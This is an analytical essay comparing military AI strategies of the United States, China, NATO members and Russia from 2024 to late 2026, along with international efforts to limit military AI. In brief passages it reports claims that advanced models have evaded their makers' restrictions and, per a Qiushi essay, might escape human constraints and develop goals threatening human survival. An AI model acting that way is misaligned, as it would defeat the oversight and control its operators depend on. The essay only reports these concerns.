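In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which was partly a plan for getting ahead in AI. The White House (2024) wrote that American security institutions had "historically triumphed" in eras of technological change, and its examples included aircraft, space systems and cyber tools. That summary is flattering, since American bombers flew unescorted to Schweinfurt with heavy losses and Chinese hackers stayed inside American utilities for five years.

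A companion framework set the limits. Agencies could not use AI to remove people from presidential decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff were overseeing it. For other high-impact uses, they had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. The framework restricted how agencies used AI but not how much the United States could build. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach for technologies that inspectors cannot check, although the United States was binding only itself.

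### "Speed wins"

Trump had begun undoing this approach days after taking office in January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that he ordered officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI, and that in July the White House declared a race for "global dominance" in the technology. The same year, the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which spreads AI through the department and oversees its responsible use, from the deputy secretary to the research and engineering chief. Some analysts feared that the move would reduce the office's influence, but its acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network in *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had let the office work much faster.

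Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the new military strategy in a six-page memo on 9 January 2026. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX headquarters, he named Cameron Stanley as the new head of the CDAO. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account by Lopez, presented Stanley's team as the people who would clear obstacles.

Hegseth wrote the Department of War memo in the language of a contest between states. He used "dominance" six times and "race" five times, once in the phrase "the AI arms race". He used "deterrence" once and never used "stability" or "escalation". "Escalate" appears twice, both times about referring a bureaucratic dispute to a more senior official. He also never used "superiority", which fits the word's narrow meaning in joint doctrine, because he wanted to extend a lead that he believed the United States already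 had, in a race he expected to last for "the foreseeable future".

Word counts are a crude test. The memo is an order to managers about buying and using software, so escalation might be covered in other documents. But the Space Force's guide for planners, which also promotes superiority, at least includes a warning against ruining the orbits that everyone uses, and Hegseth's memo has no comparable warning.

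The strategy relies mainly on seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies look for new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, so that forces can prepare for enemies who use AI |
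| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Changing deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Leading American AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress monthly, and each had six months to produce a first demonstration. Every service and command also had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the same model.

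The memo mentions deterrence only in its one-sentence description of Project Grant. Hegseth wanted to replace "speculation" with pressure that has "interpretable results". This probably means moving forces or signalling in varied ways, then using AI to judge how the rival reacts. If it worked, commanders would have better evidence about what deters China or Russia. But a government that finds American forces behaving unpredictably near its coast cannot know that the purpose is to measure its response. Russian defenders face the same difficulty when they find an American team inside their networks.

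Agent Network is more likely to affect what happens in a war. An agent that proposes targets is a decision-support system, so a person still chooses, but the agent determines which options that person sees.

### Is slowness really the greater risk?

The memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" has drawn particular notice. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. Hegseth did not define the word and may partly have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. The technical meaning is at least as likely, because the sentence follows a passage on learning speed and adoption.

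Hegseth's memo ranks speed above further testing for all military AI, but whether that ranking is right depends on the system. Suppose that a month's delay in fielding an AI tool loses one unit of military advantage, and that a month of extra testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Testing is worth the delay if a failure would be worse than losing about 33 units (1 ÷ 0.03). A failure in a program that drafts supply orders would do little harm, so Hegseth's ranking is sensible there. A failure in one that picks targets near a nuclear power's forces could be far worse than losing 33 units.

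The administration's case for speed is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Replicator showed how slowly the department can move even when its leaders urgently want a technology. AI models also improve so quickly that a force using last year's model may have to defend its networks against attackers using this year's. In Ukraine, drone makers and the units that fly the drones constantly modify them as the enemy adapts, and Hegseth has said the war's lesson is to build a system that can adapt in the same way.

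This explains the memo's rule that the latest models must be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, which Hegseth made a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The rule makes thorough testing difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a system makes a serious error in fewer than one case in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a serious error. They can run that many automated trials in a day, but trials in which real operators use the system under pressure take much longer. Testers may also have to start again with a new model, because it may behave differently from the last one.

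Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove when they slow experiments and fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy and no statute requires its reviews, so on a plain reading the board could waive them, although the directive has its own waiver procedure.

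Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sees no conflict between responsibility and speed. He told Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. Soldiers will not use a tool they distrust, and will use it badly if they trust it too much.

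The Pentagon has few people to do this work. Oliverio reported on an October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit found that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April. The council that should coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so the neglect began before Trump returned to office. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken up staff time.

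### NSPM-11: an "enduring advantage", under control

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a broader text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Memorandum 25 and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. In it, he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which amounts to dominance. The memorandum does not contain the words "stability", "escalation" or "deterrence".

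Trump blamed earlier governments for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of military AI and for dependence on single suppliers. He accused rivals of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He argued that AI could protect soldiers and make strikes precise enough to spare civilians.

Trump also required AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which Hegseth had not done in January. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct what a system does. Agencies must test and verify their systems, and Trump gave them 120 days to draft standard methods for doing so.

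Observers read the memorandum in opposite ways. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" and linked it to evidence that advanced models had evaded their makers' restrictions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The civil liberties group EPIC was harsher, arguing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

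Klare and the critics of NSPM-11 disagree partly because they compare it with different documents. It is more careful than the January memo, as Klare says, but looser than Memorandum 25, as its critics say. The old framework named specific uses that agencies had to avoid, whereas NSPM-11 mostly sets qualities that systems should have and requires agencies to obey existing law. It does not mention nuclear weapons. Congress had already declared, in its defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not weaken the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, and that statement still applies. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a new governance policy within 90 days, and either may restore some of the older prohibitions.

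Control over AI also does not ensure stability between states. A controllable system is less likely to attack by accident, which reduces the risk of a war that nobody wants. But a rival also fears what the United States could do on purpose, and a drone force that obeys orders perfectly is more alarming in that respect than one that often fails. Trump's requirements would therefore make American AI safer for American commanders without making Beijing less worried about the American lead.

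### Who sets the limits

The January memo ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. Hegseth wanted models without company rules that might restrict lawful military operations.

This policy led almost immediately to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. In contract talks in February, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, according to Klare. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI and declared the company a "supply chain risk". In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by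 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings.

NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with the memorandum, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

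The government has a good argument, since no army wants a supplier that can switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle, and voters did not elect the companies. The companies' defenders can reply that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law lags behind the technology. No American statute requires a person to choose each target, so in practice the limits on autonomous weapons come from a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite.

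### The missing revision

NSPM-11 required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify its defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so a finished revision would be hard to keep secret for long.

The text now in force is therefore from January 2023 and predates most of the AI the Pentagon uses today. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out that the directive does not set specific testing procedures for AI, and that Trump ordered the update soon after American forces used AI in large operations in Venezuela and Iran.

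CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the present definitions miss the software that matters most. In its view, a system that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone or missile delivers the explosive. Under the present definitions, a missile is semi-autonomous if an operator selected its target, so it needs no senior review. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer approves them, the officer has a minute for each, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

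Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants updated definitions but would keep the existing structure. That is more practical if the Pentagon wants a text soon, and would be easier for allies who have modelled their positions on the American one. But a wider definition would bring more systems under senior review, and a department that treats reviews as blockers has little reason to want that. The delay may instead be routine, since the directive's previous revision took years.

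### Stability in the defence strategy, dominance in the AI strategy

Two weeks after the AI memo, the Pentagon published its 2026 National Defense Strategy, which covers all its forces. The strategy's tone towards China is markedly different from the memo's. It aims to deter China through strength and avoid confrontation, denies any wish to dominate the country, and calls for wider military talks with Beijing to support "strategic stability". It mentions AI only briefly, as one means of rebuilding the arms industry. The Department of the Air Force issued its own AI strategy in April.

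The two positions are compatible if AI dominance is only a means of deterrence. Hegseth might argue that a clear lead deters China and strengthens Washington's position in talks. But the effects of AI dominance would extend beyond AI. If it helped the United States find Chinese missile submarines, it would undermine the nuclear balance that Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, conceded in August. Neither the strategy nor the memo specifies which uses of AI the United States would rule out to preserve stability.

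### A new name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office to match.

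The order does not by itself change what the military may do. NSPM-11 takes its definition of AI from a federal statute, which only Congress can amend. The risk is in how foreigners interpret the new term. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The government's website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, now describes a race for "global dominance in super intelligence", while the 2025 plan used "artificial intelligence". A Chinese planner who takes the words literally would conclude that Washington is pursuing something far more ambitious than better software.

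### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring military AI closer to the status of a domain than it has ever been. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of drones and robots, and that each military department would create new specialist careers in autonomy. Hegseth wanted "institutional knowledge and career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters". In July he had put the department's scattered programmes for unmanned systems under one manager, as Williams (2026) described in *Under new management*.

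Cyber Command began in 2010 as a subordinate part of Strategic Command and became a full combatant command only in 2018, whereas the new command would start as one. Cyber Command's forces also operate in their own domain, the world's networks. The new command would instead be organized around a type of equipment, autonomous machines, which operate on land, at sea and in the air.

An interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo that the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, signed on 30 November, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The services were to receive instructions on robotics careers by 4 December. West and Strasiser want to discuss the new authorities with Congress by 31 December and to send Trump a candidate for commander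 by 7 January. The command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027.

They described the command's mission partly as "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment with drones that cost less than their targets. Nitze applied the same test to missile defence, and cheap drones pass it more easily than orbital interceptors do. Passing it is little evidence of stability, because Jervis expected arms races to be hardest to stop when attacking weapons are cheap.

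Hegseth took the project's name from the battle of 1415 in which outnumbered English archers beat French knights in heavy armour. Vincent noted that Hegseth did not mention the end of the war, which France won in 1453 after learning to use artillery.

He also announced Project Meridian, which will identify the domains that American forces must conquer and the technologies they will need. Its directors are Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril. Musk and Luckey know the technology well, but their companies sell it to the Pentagon and, like the military services, would gain from a new domain.

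A new combatant command with its own purchasing powers needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass it, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers to let the command start work, but the next defence secretary could take them back.

In summer 2026, a Senate panel working on the fiscal 2027 defence bill approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Both chambers must still pass the same text. If limits on autonomous weapons become law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them, and a future administration could not remove them with a memo.

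## Military AI strategy in China, Russia and NATO countries

China's plans for its own armed forces call for faster adoption of AI, while its diplomatic papers ask every country to show restraint. NATO and its European members promise to adopt military AI quickly and use it responsibly, and their firmest limits concern nuclear weapons. Russia has promised less restraint than China or the NATO countries.

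### Intelligentized warfare

In July 2017, three months after the Pentagon started Project Maven, China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The council wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns the economy, but it also calls for AI to support military command, war games and equipment. That October Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the "intelligentization" of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

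Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three stages. Mechanization gave armies engines and armour, informatization linked them through networks, and intelligentization adds AI to analyse the data those networks carry. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains how intelligentization fits PLA doctrine, which holds that success in any domain depends on information dominance. Under "system destruction warfare", the PLA would paralyse an enemy by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as sensors, communication networks and command posts. Under "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find those points. It would combine reports from satellites, drones and ships, identify the radar or relay station whose loss would most weaken the enemy, and suggest a weapon to use against it.

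This Chinese doctrine seeks superiority. It carries the danger that Posen found in NATO's plans for conventional war, because a Chinese strike on a communications link that looks ordinary could also cut nuclear communications.

In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and admitted that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) lagged far behind the leading militaries. Some officers had already gone further, including Chen Hanghui of an army command college, who predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for the human mind and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study of Chinese articles on the subject, *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), also describes a PLA preparing for a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

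The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, covers intelligentized warfare and discusses AI as a field of military rivalry alongside space, cyberspace and the deep sea. Party documents use similar language. In his report to the 2022 congress, Xi called for more "new-domain forces with new combat capabilities". Chinese writers therefore come closer than the Pentagon to treating AI as a domain, but their category of new domains is loose and can also include biology and the polar regions. When Xi reorganised the PLA in April 2024, he created separate forces for space, cyberspace and information networks, but none for AI.

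China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. According to the defence intelligence publisher Janes, the plan prioritises the PLA's move towards intelligentized warfare. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang found several items that were in no earlier plan under Xi, including unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of data resources, and an improved "green channel" for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Tang also took the repetition of old goals as a sign that earlier reforms had disappointed Xi. For example, Xi has wanted civilian firms to take a larger part in military programmes since at least 2017, but many still struggle to get in.

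The same part of the plan calls for stronger deterrent forces to preserve global strategic stability. Chinese planners seem to want a balance in nuclear weapons and an advantage in conventional war, which is roughly what the United States wanted after 1972.

### China's language of restraint

In December 2021 China presented its views on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks all countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and to prevent escalation and damage to strategic stability. It calls for weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, and asks countries not to field technologies too early if they might cause serious harm. It also asks governments to remove "man-made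 barriers" in science and technology. The barriers that mattered most to Beijing at the time were American restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN, repeated the call for consensus through dialogue. In November 2025 the government issued a white paper on arms control. The text posted by the ministry says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence adds that China develops its military AI in line with "global military revolution trends". In practice that means keeping up with whoever is ahead, which is how most countries in an arms race could describe their own part in it.

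Neither the 2021 paper nor the white paper's section on AI mentions nuclear weapons. China made its clearest commitment on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control any decision to use them.

The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, on 16 November 2026. The author, who signed as Qing Yuan, argued that AI command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could easily escalate a conflict quickly. Qing Yuan added that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that threaten human survival. Qing Yuan proposed that governments first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build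 trust, and leave limits on autonomous weapons to a long-term dialogue.

### Is the caution sincere?

Sceptics think that Beijing wants to slow down a stronger rival and improve its own image. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes the 2021 paper as an attempt to look like a responsible power. The Chinese proposals would mostly restrict the United States, since a ban on seeking absolute advantage affects whichever country is closest to having one. Removing technological barriers would give Chinese developers better chips. China and Russia's 2008 draft treaty on space weapons was one-sided in the same way.

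In papers for UN talks, Chinese diplomats have defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly, listing several features such a weapon would have, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that, so banning it would barely constrain China. Meanwhile, Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes the PLA's planned intelligentization as a drive for a decisive edge over the United States.

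The PLA has also been unreliable about the military contacts that prevent accidents. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, records that in late 2024 the PLA refused a meeting with the American defence secretary and ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon concluded that Beijing uses such contacts to reward or punish Washington. Officers from the two countries still met that year in a working group on crisis communications, so the PLA had not abandoned such contacts entirely.

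The best evidence that Chinese concern about AI is sincere comes from specialist journals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, many of these experts worried that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly as far as nuclear war. They wrote in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to tailor their views to Washington. The articles predate the large language models that armed forces now use, but the *Qiushi* essay suggests that the worry has since reached Party theorists. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic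 researchers were warning about.

The Party also has its own reason to fear machines that disobey. It insists on absolute leadership of the armed forces, a principle repeated in the five-year plan. A weapon that chooses its own targets, or a model that develops its own goals, would weaken that control just as a disloyal general would.

The *Qiushi* essay supports both readings, because it also blames countries that have repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls for the mistrust that blocks cooperation on military AI. Beijing is most likely sincere about the dangers of losing control of AI and of nuclear war, where restraint would protect China too. Its case against "absolute military advantage" is more self-serving, because China is behind, but it could still be correct. The Soviet Union had selfish reasons to oppose Reagan's orbital weapons, and it was still right that they could have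 undermined deterrence.

Actions that require China to give something up would be better evidence than more papers. The Pentagon publishes its rules for approving autonomous weapons. China does not appear to have published comparable rules, so outsiders cannot tell what "human control" requires of a Chinese officer.

### What the PLA has bought

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support systems. All major armed forces want these, but the PLA also sees them as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Since about 2015, Chinese military newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or cope with surprises. Software could help such officers, but they are also the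 least likely to notice its mistakes.

One PLA unit wanted software that would gather news of international events and predict their "future direction". Even good software can produce misleading forecasts. Suppose that a rival prepares an attack in one week out of 1,000, and that the software detects 95 per cent of those preparations but also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of ordinary weeks. Over 100,000 weeks it would give 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. A commander who took "95 per cent accurate" to mean a 95 per cent chance of attack would put the risk far above the level at which striking first looks better in Schelling's calculation.

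Other requests were for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea and to counter American satellites. Finding attack submarines would help China in a war over Taiwan, but the same ability would threaten missile submarines, as in Jervis's Cold War example. Like the US Navy, the PLA is therefore looking for a capability that could damage the strategic stability its country's diplomats defend.

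The requests show what the PLA wants rather than what it has. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system, and classified purchases do not appear. Contract notices are slightly better evidence of actual purchases. In a separate study, CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations, 78 per cent of which won only one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead the field. Many of the other contracts look like trial orders, though a single trial can lead to a large secret contract.

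The Department of War reported that the unmanned systems China advertised in 2024 as using AI for navigation and coordination generally still needed people to program fixed targets, pilot them remotely or guide them closely. It also reported that Chinese companies' claims about advanced swarms and drones that fly alongside fighter jets were mostly promises for the future, and that the PLA was still writing its doctrine for intelligentized warfare. These findings deserve some trust because the Pentagon usually has an interest in making China look strong, but they describe 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

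*China Bets Big on Military AI* (Bresnick) names three obstacles: dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and centralised decision-making that may stop officers from using AI advice quickly. The Pentagon reports that Chinese companies work around the first. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from Taiwan after American export controls began. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. If so, China gains part of any new American lead without espionage or chip smuggling. So far, shortages of chips, staff and experience have limited Chinese military AI more than the caution expressed in China's diplomatic papers.

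### NATO

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. They said in its published summary that AI could "strengthen our technological edge" but would also make threats arrive faster. They accepted six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. These closely resemble the five principles the Pentagon had adopted the year before.

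NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 in response to generative AI, saying it wanted to speed up the use of AI "in a safe and responsible way". The revision keeps the original strategy's six principles, plans a network of testing facilities across the alliance and puts more emphasis on AI-generated disinformation. It contains almost nothing on escalation between states or nuclear command, partly because NATO's nuclear weapons belong to individual members and partly because more than thirty governments must agree on the text.

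NATO has since adopted AI faster than it has developed policy for it. In March 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters, about six months after stating the need. That June, at a summit in The Hague, leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within two years. NATO is pursuing a mild form of superiority, in that it wants an edge over Russia but mentions no wish to dominate anyone. Its written limits on AI are still only general principles, even as it buys specific systems.

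### Britain and France

Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) sets the aim of becoming "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". Two of its four objectives correspond to superiority and stability. One is to adopt AI "at pace and scale for Defence advantage", and the other is to shape AI worldwide to promote security and stability.

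British ministers also promised that, however their strategic systems use AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", this promise also covers the warnings that reach a leader. The promise that Xi and Biden made in 2024 covers only the decision itself, so a president who launched because AI had wrongly reported an attack would not have broken it.

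The UK's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), led by the former NATO secretary-general George Robertson, shifted the emphasis towards readiness for war. It called for a "Digital Targeting Web" by 2027, a network that passes targets from any sensor to any suitable weapon, and the government promised about £1 billion for it. The review also suggested an army in which crewed vehicles make up only a fifth of the force and the rest consists of reusable drones and single-use drones or munitions. It was responding to the war in Ukraine and to doubts about how far Europe can rely on American forces. It did not withdraw the promises of 2022 or add comparable ones about AI. British policy therefore still combines the pursuit of speed with the 2022 promises, but most of the new money is for speed.

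In April 2019 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not leave decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. A ministry report made this policy that September. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee said that France should reject fully autonomous lethal weapons but may develop weapons with some autonomous functions under a human commander.

France nevertheless wants to lead Europe in defence AI and rank among the top three countries in the world. Sébastien Lecornu, then defence minister, set that goal in March 2024 when he announced a new agency for the field, and he planned to spend about €300 million a year. The agency is building its own computing centre for secret data because France does not want its forces to depend on American suppliers. France is therefore seeking independence as much as superiority. The limit France set, like the American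 directive, does not cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

### Russia

In September 2017 President Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge, though people often quote the first remark as a bid for dominance. Russia's national AI strategy, published in 2019 and revised in 2024, deals almost entirely with civilian uses. The defence ministry set up a department for AI in 2022 and approved a concept for weapons that use AI. Foreigners know the concept mainly from the papers Russian diplomats submit to the UN. According to these papers, people remain responsible for such weapons and existing law is enough to govern them, so Russia opposes a new treaty.

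Russia does not appear to have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Britain, France, the United States and China have. It also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts the system is not fully automatic, because a few officers in a bunker would make the final decision. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

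Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 is more relevant to AI than its AI policy. The doctrine says that reliable information that a mass of aircraft, missiles or drones has taken off and is crossing the border can be a reason to use nuclear weapons. Russia thus linked its nuclear threshold to drones, which its opponents are building in large numbers, while launching waves of them at Ukraine. In 2025 it also created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems, which gives more officers a stake in them. Russia cannot expect to dominate AI because its technology industry is small and its access to chips is limited. It relies on nuclear threats to offset the lead of others and keeps its freedom to use whatever autonomous weapons it can build.

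### The documents compared

All the limits in these documents concern how forces use AI. No government has accepted a limit on how capable its military AI may become.

| Document | Stated aim | Escalation and nuclear command | Limits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI development plan (2017) | Lead the world in AI innovation by 2030 | Not a subject of its military passages | None on military use |
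| China, position paper (2021) | No country should seek "absolute military advantage" | Warns of miscalculation and escalation; silent on nuclear command | Human control and the ability to suspend weapons, with no detail |
| China, arms control white paper (2025) | Develop military AI without an "AI arms race" | Supports strategic stability; no mention of nuclear command in the AI section | Human control, with no detail |
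| China, 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | Faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces | Stronger deterrent forces for strategic stability | None on military AI |
| China, *Qiushi* essay (2026), not formal policy | Keep AI under human control | Warns that algorithms' errors could escalate a conflict | None; proposes talks on less sensitive subjects first |
| United States, AI strategy and NSPM-11 (2026) | Dominance; a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" | Neither text deals with either subject | Controllable systems and existing law; rules on autonomous weapons under revision |
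| NATO, revised AI strategy (2024) | Faster adoption, "in a safe and responsible way" | Almost nothing | Six general principles |
| Britain, defence AI strategy (2022) | Most effective defence organisation "for our size" | Recognises the risk of escalation | Political control of nuclear weapons |
| Britain, Strategic Defence Review (2025) | Readiness for war; a targeting network by 2027 | No new promise on AI | Earlier promises still stand |
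| France, defence AI policy (2019 to 2024) | First in Europe, top three in the world | Human involvement in nuclear decisions, promised jointly in 2022 | No fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| Russia, concept for AI weapons (2022) | Develop and use weapons with AI | No known promise on nuclear command | Human responsibility under existing law |

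## International limits on military AI, 2023 to December 2026

Since 2023, governments have discussed limits on military AI in voluntary declarations, at the UN, and in meetings between the United States and China. They have not agreed on a treaty, and nothing they have signed limits what a country may build. The table lists the main texts open to many countries.

| Text | Support | Notable absentees or opponents | What it asks of governments |
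|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia | Voluntary good practice, such as testing and legal reviews |
| The Hague, "Call to Action" (2023) | More than 50 states, including the US and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite | Voluntary and very general |
| Seoul, "Blueprint for Action" (2024) | More than 60 states, including the US | China | Voluntary, but includes human control of nuclear decisions |
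| A Coruña, "Pathways to Action" (2026) | 45 states by mid-2026 | US, China | Voluntary; 20 principles |
| UN resolution on military AI (2024) | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions | Russia, North Korea | A recommendation |
| UN resolution on military AI (2025), committee vote | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | US, Russia | A recommendation |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions | US, Russia, Britain, France | A recommendation |
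| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons (2026) | Consensus, in a convention with 128 members | None could be outvoted | Two more years of talks, with the legal form undecided |

### The American declaration and the summits

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The US State Department published its own Political Declaration there and launched a revised version that November. Signatories promise to have senior officials oversee the riskiest systems, to test systems and train operators, and to ensure that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's own rules already required most of this, so Washington gave up little by asking others to do the same. The November version dropped the February version's call for human control of nuclear decisions.

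The Seoul text of September 2024 again included the promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control. China, which had signed the vaguer text in The Hague, did not sign this one. Two months later Xi Jinping made a narrower version of that promise to President Biden, so human control of nuclear weapons was probably not China's main objection.

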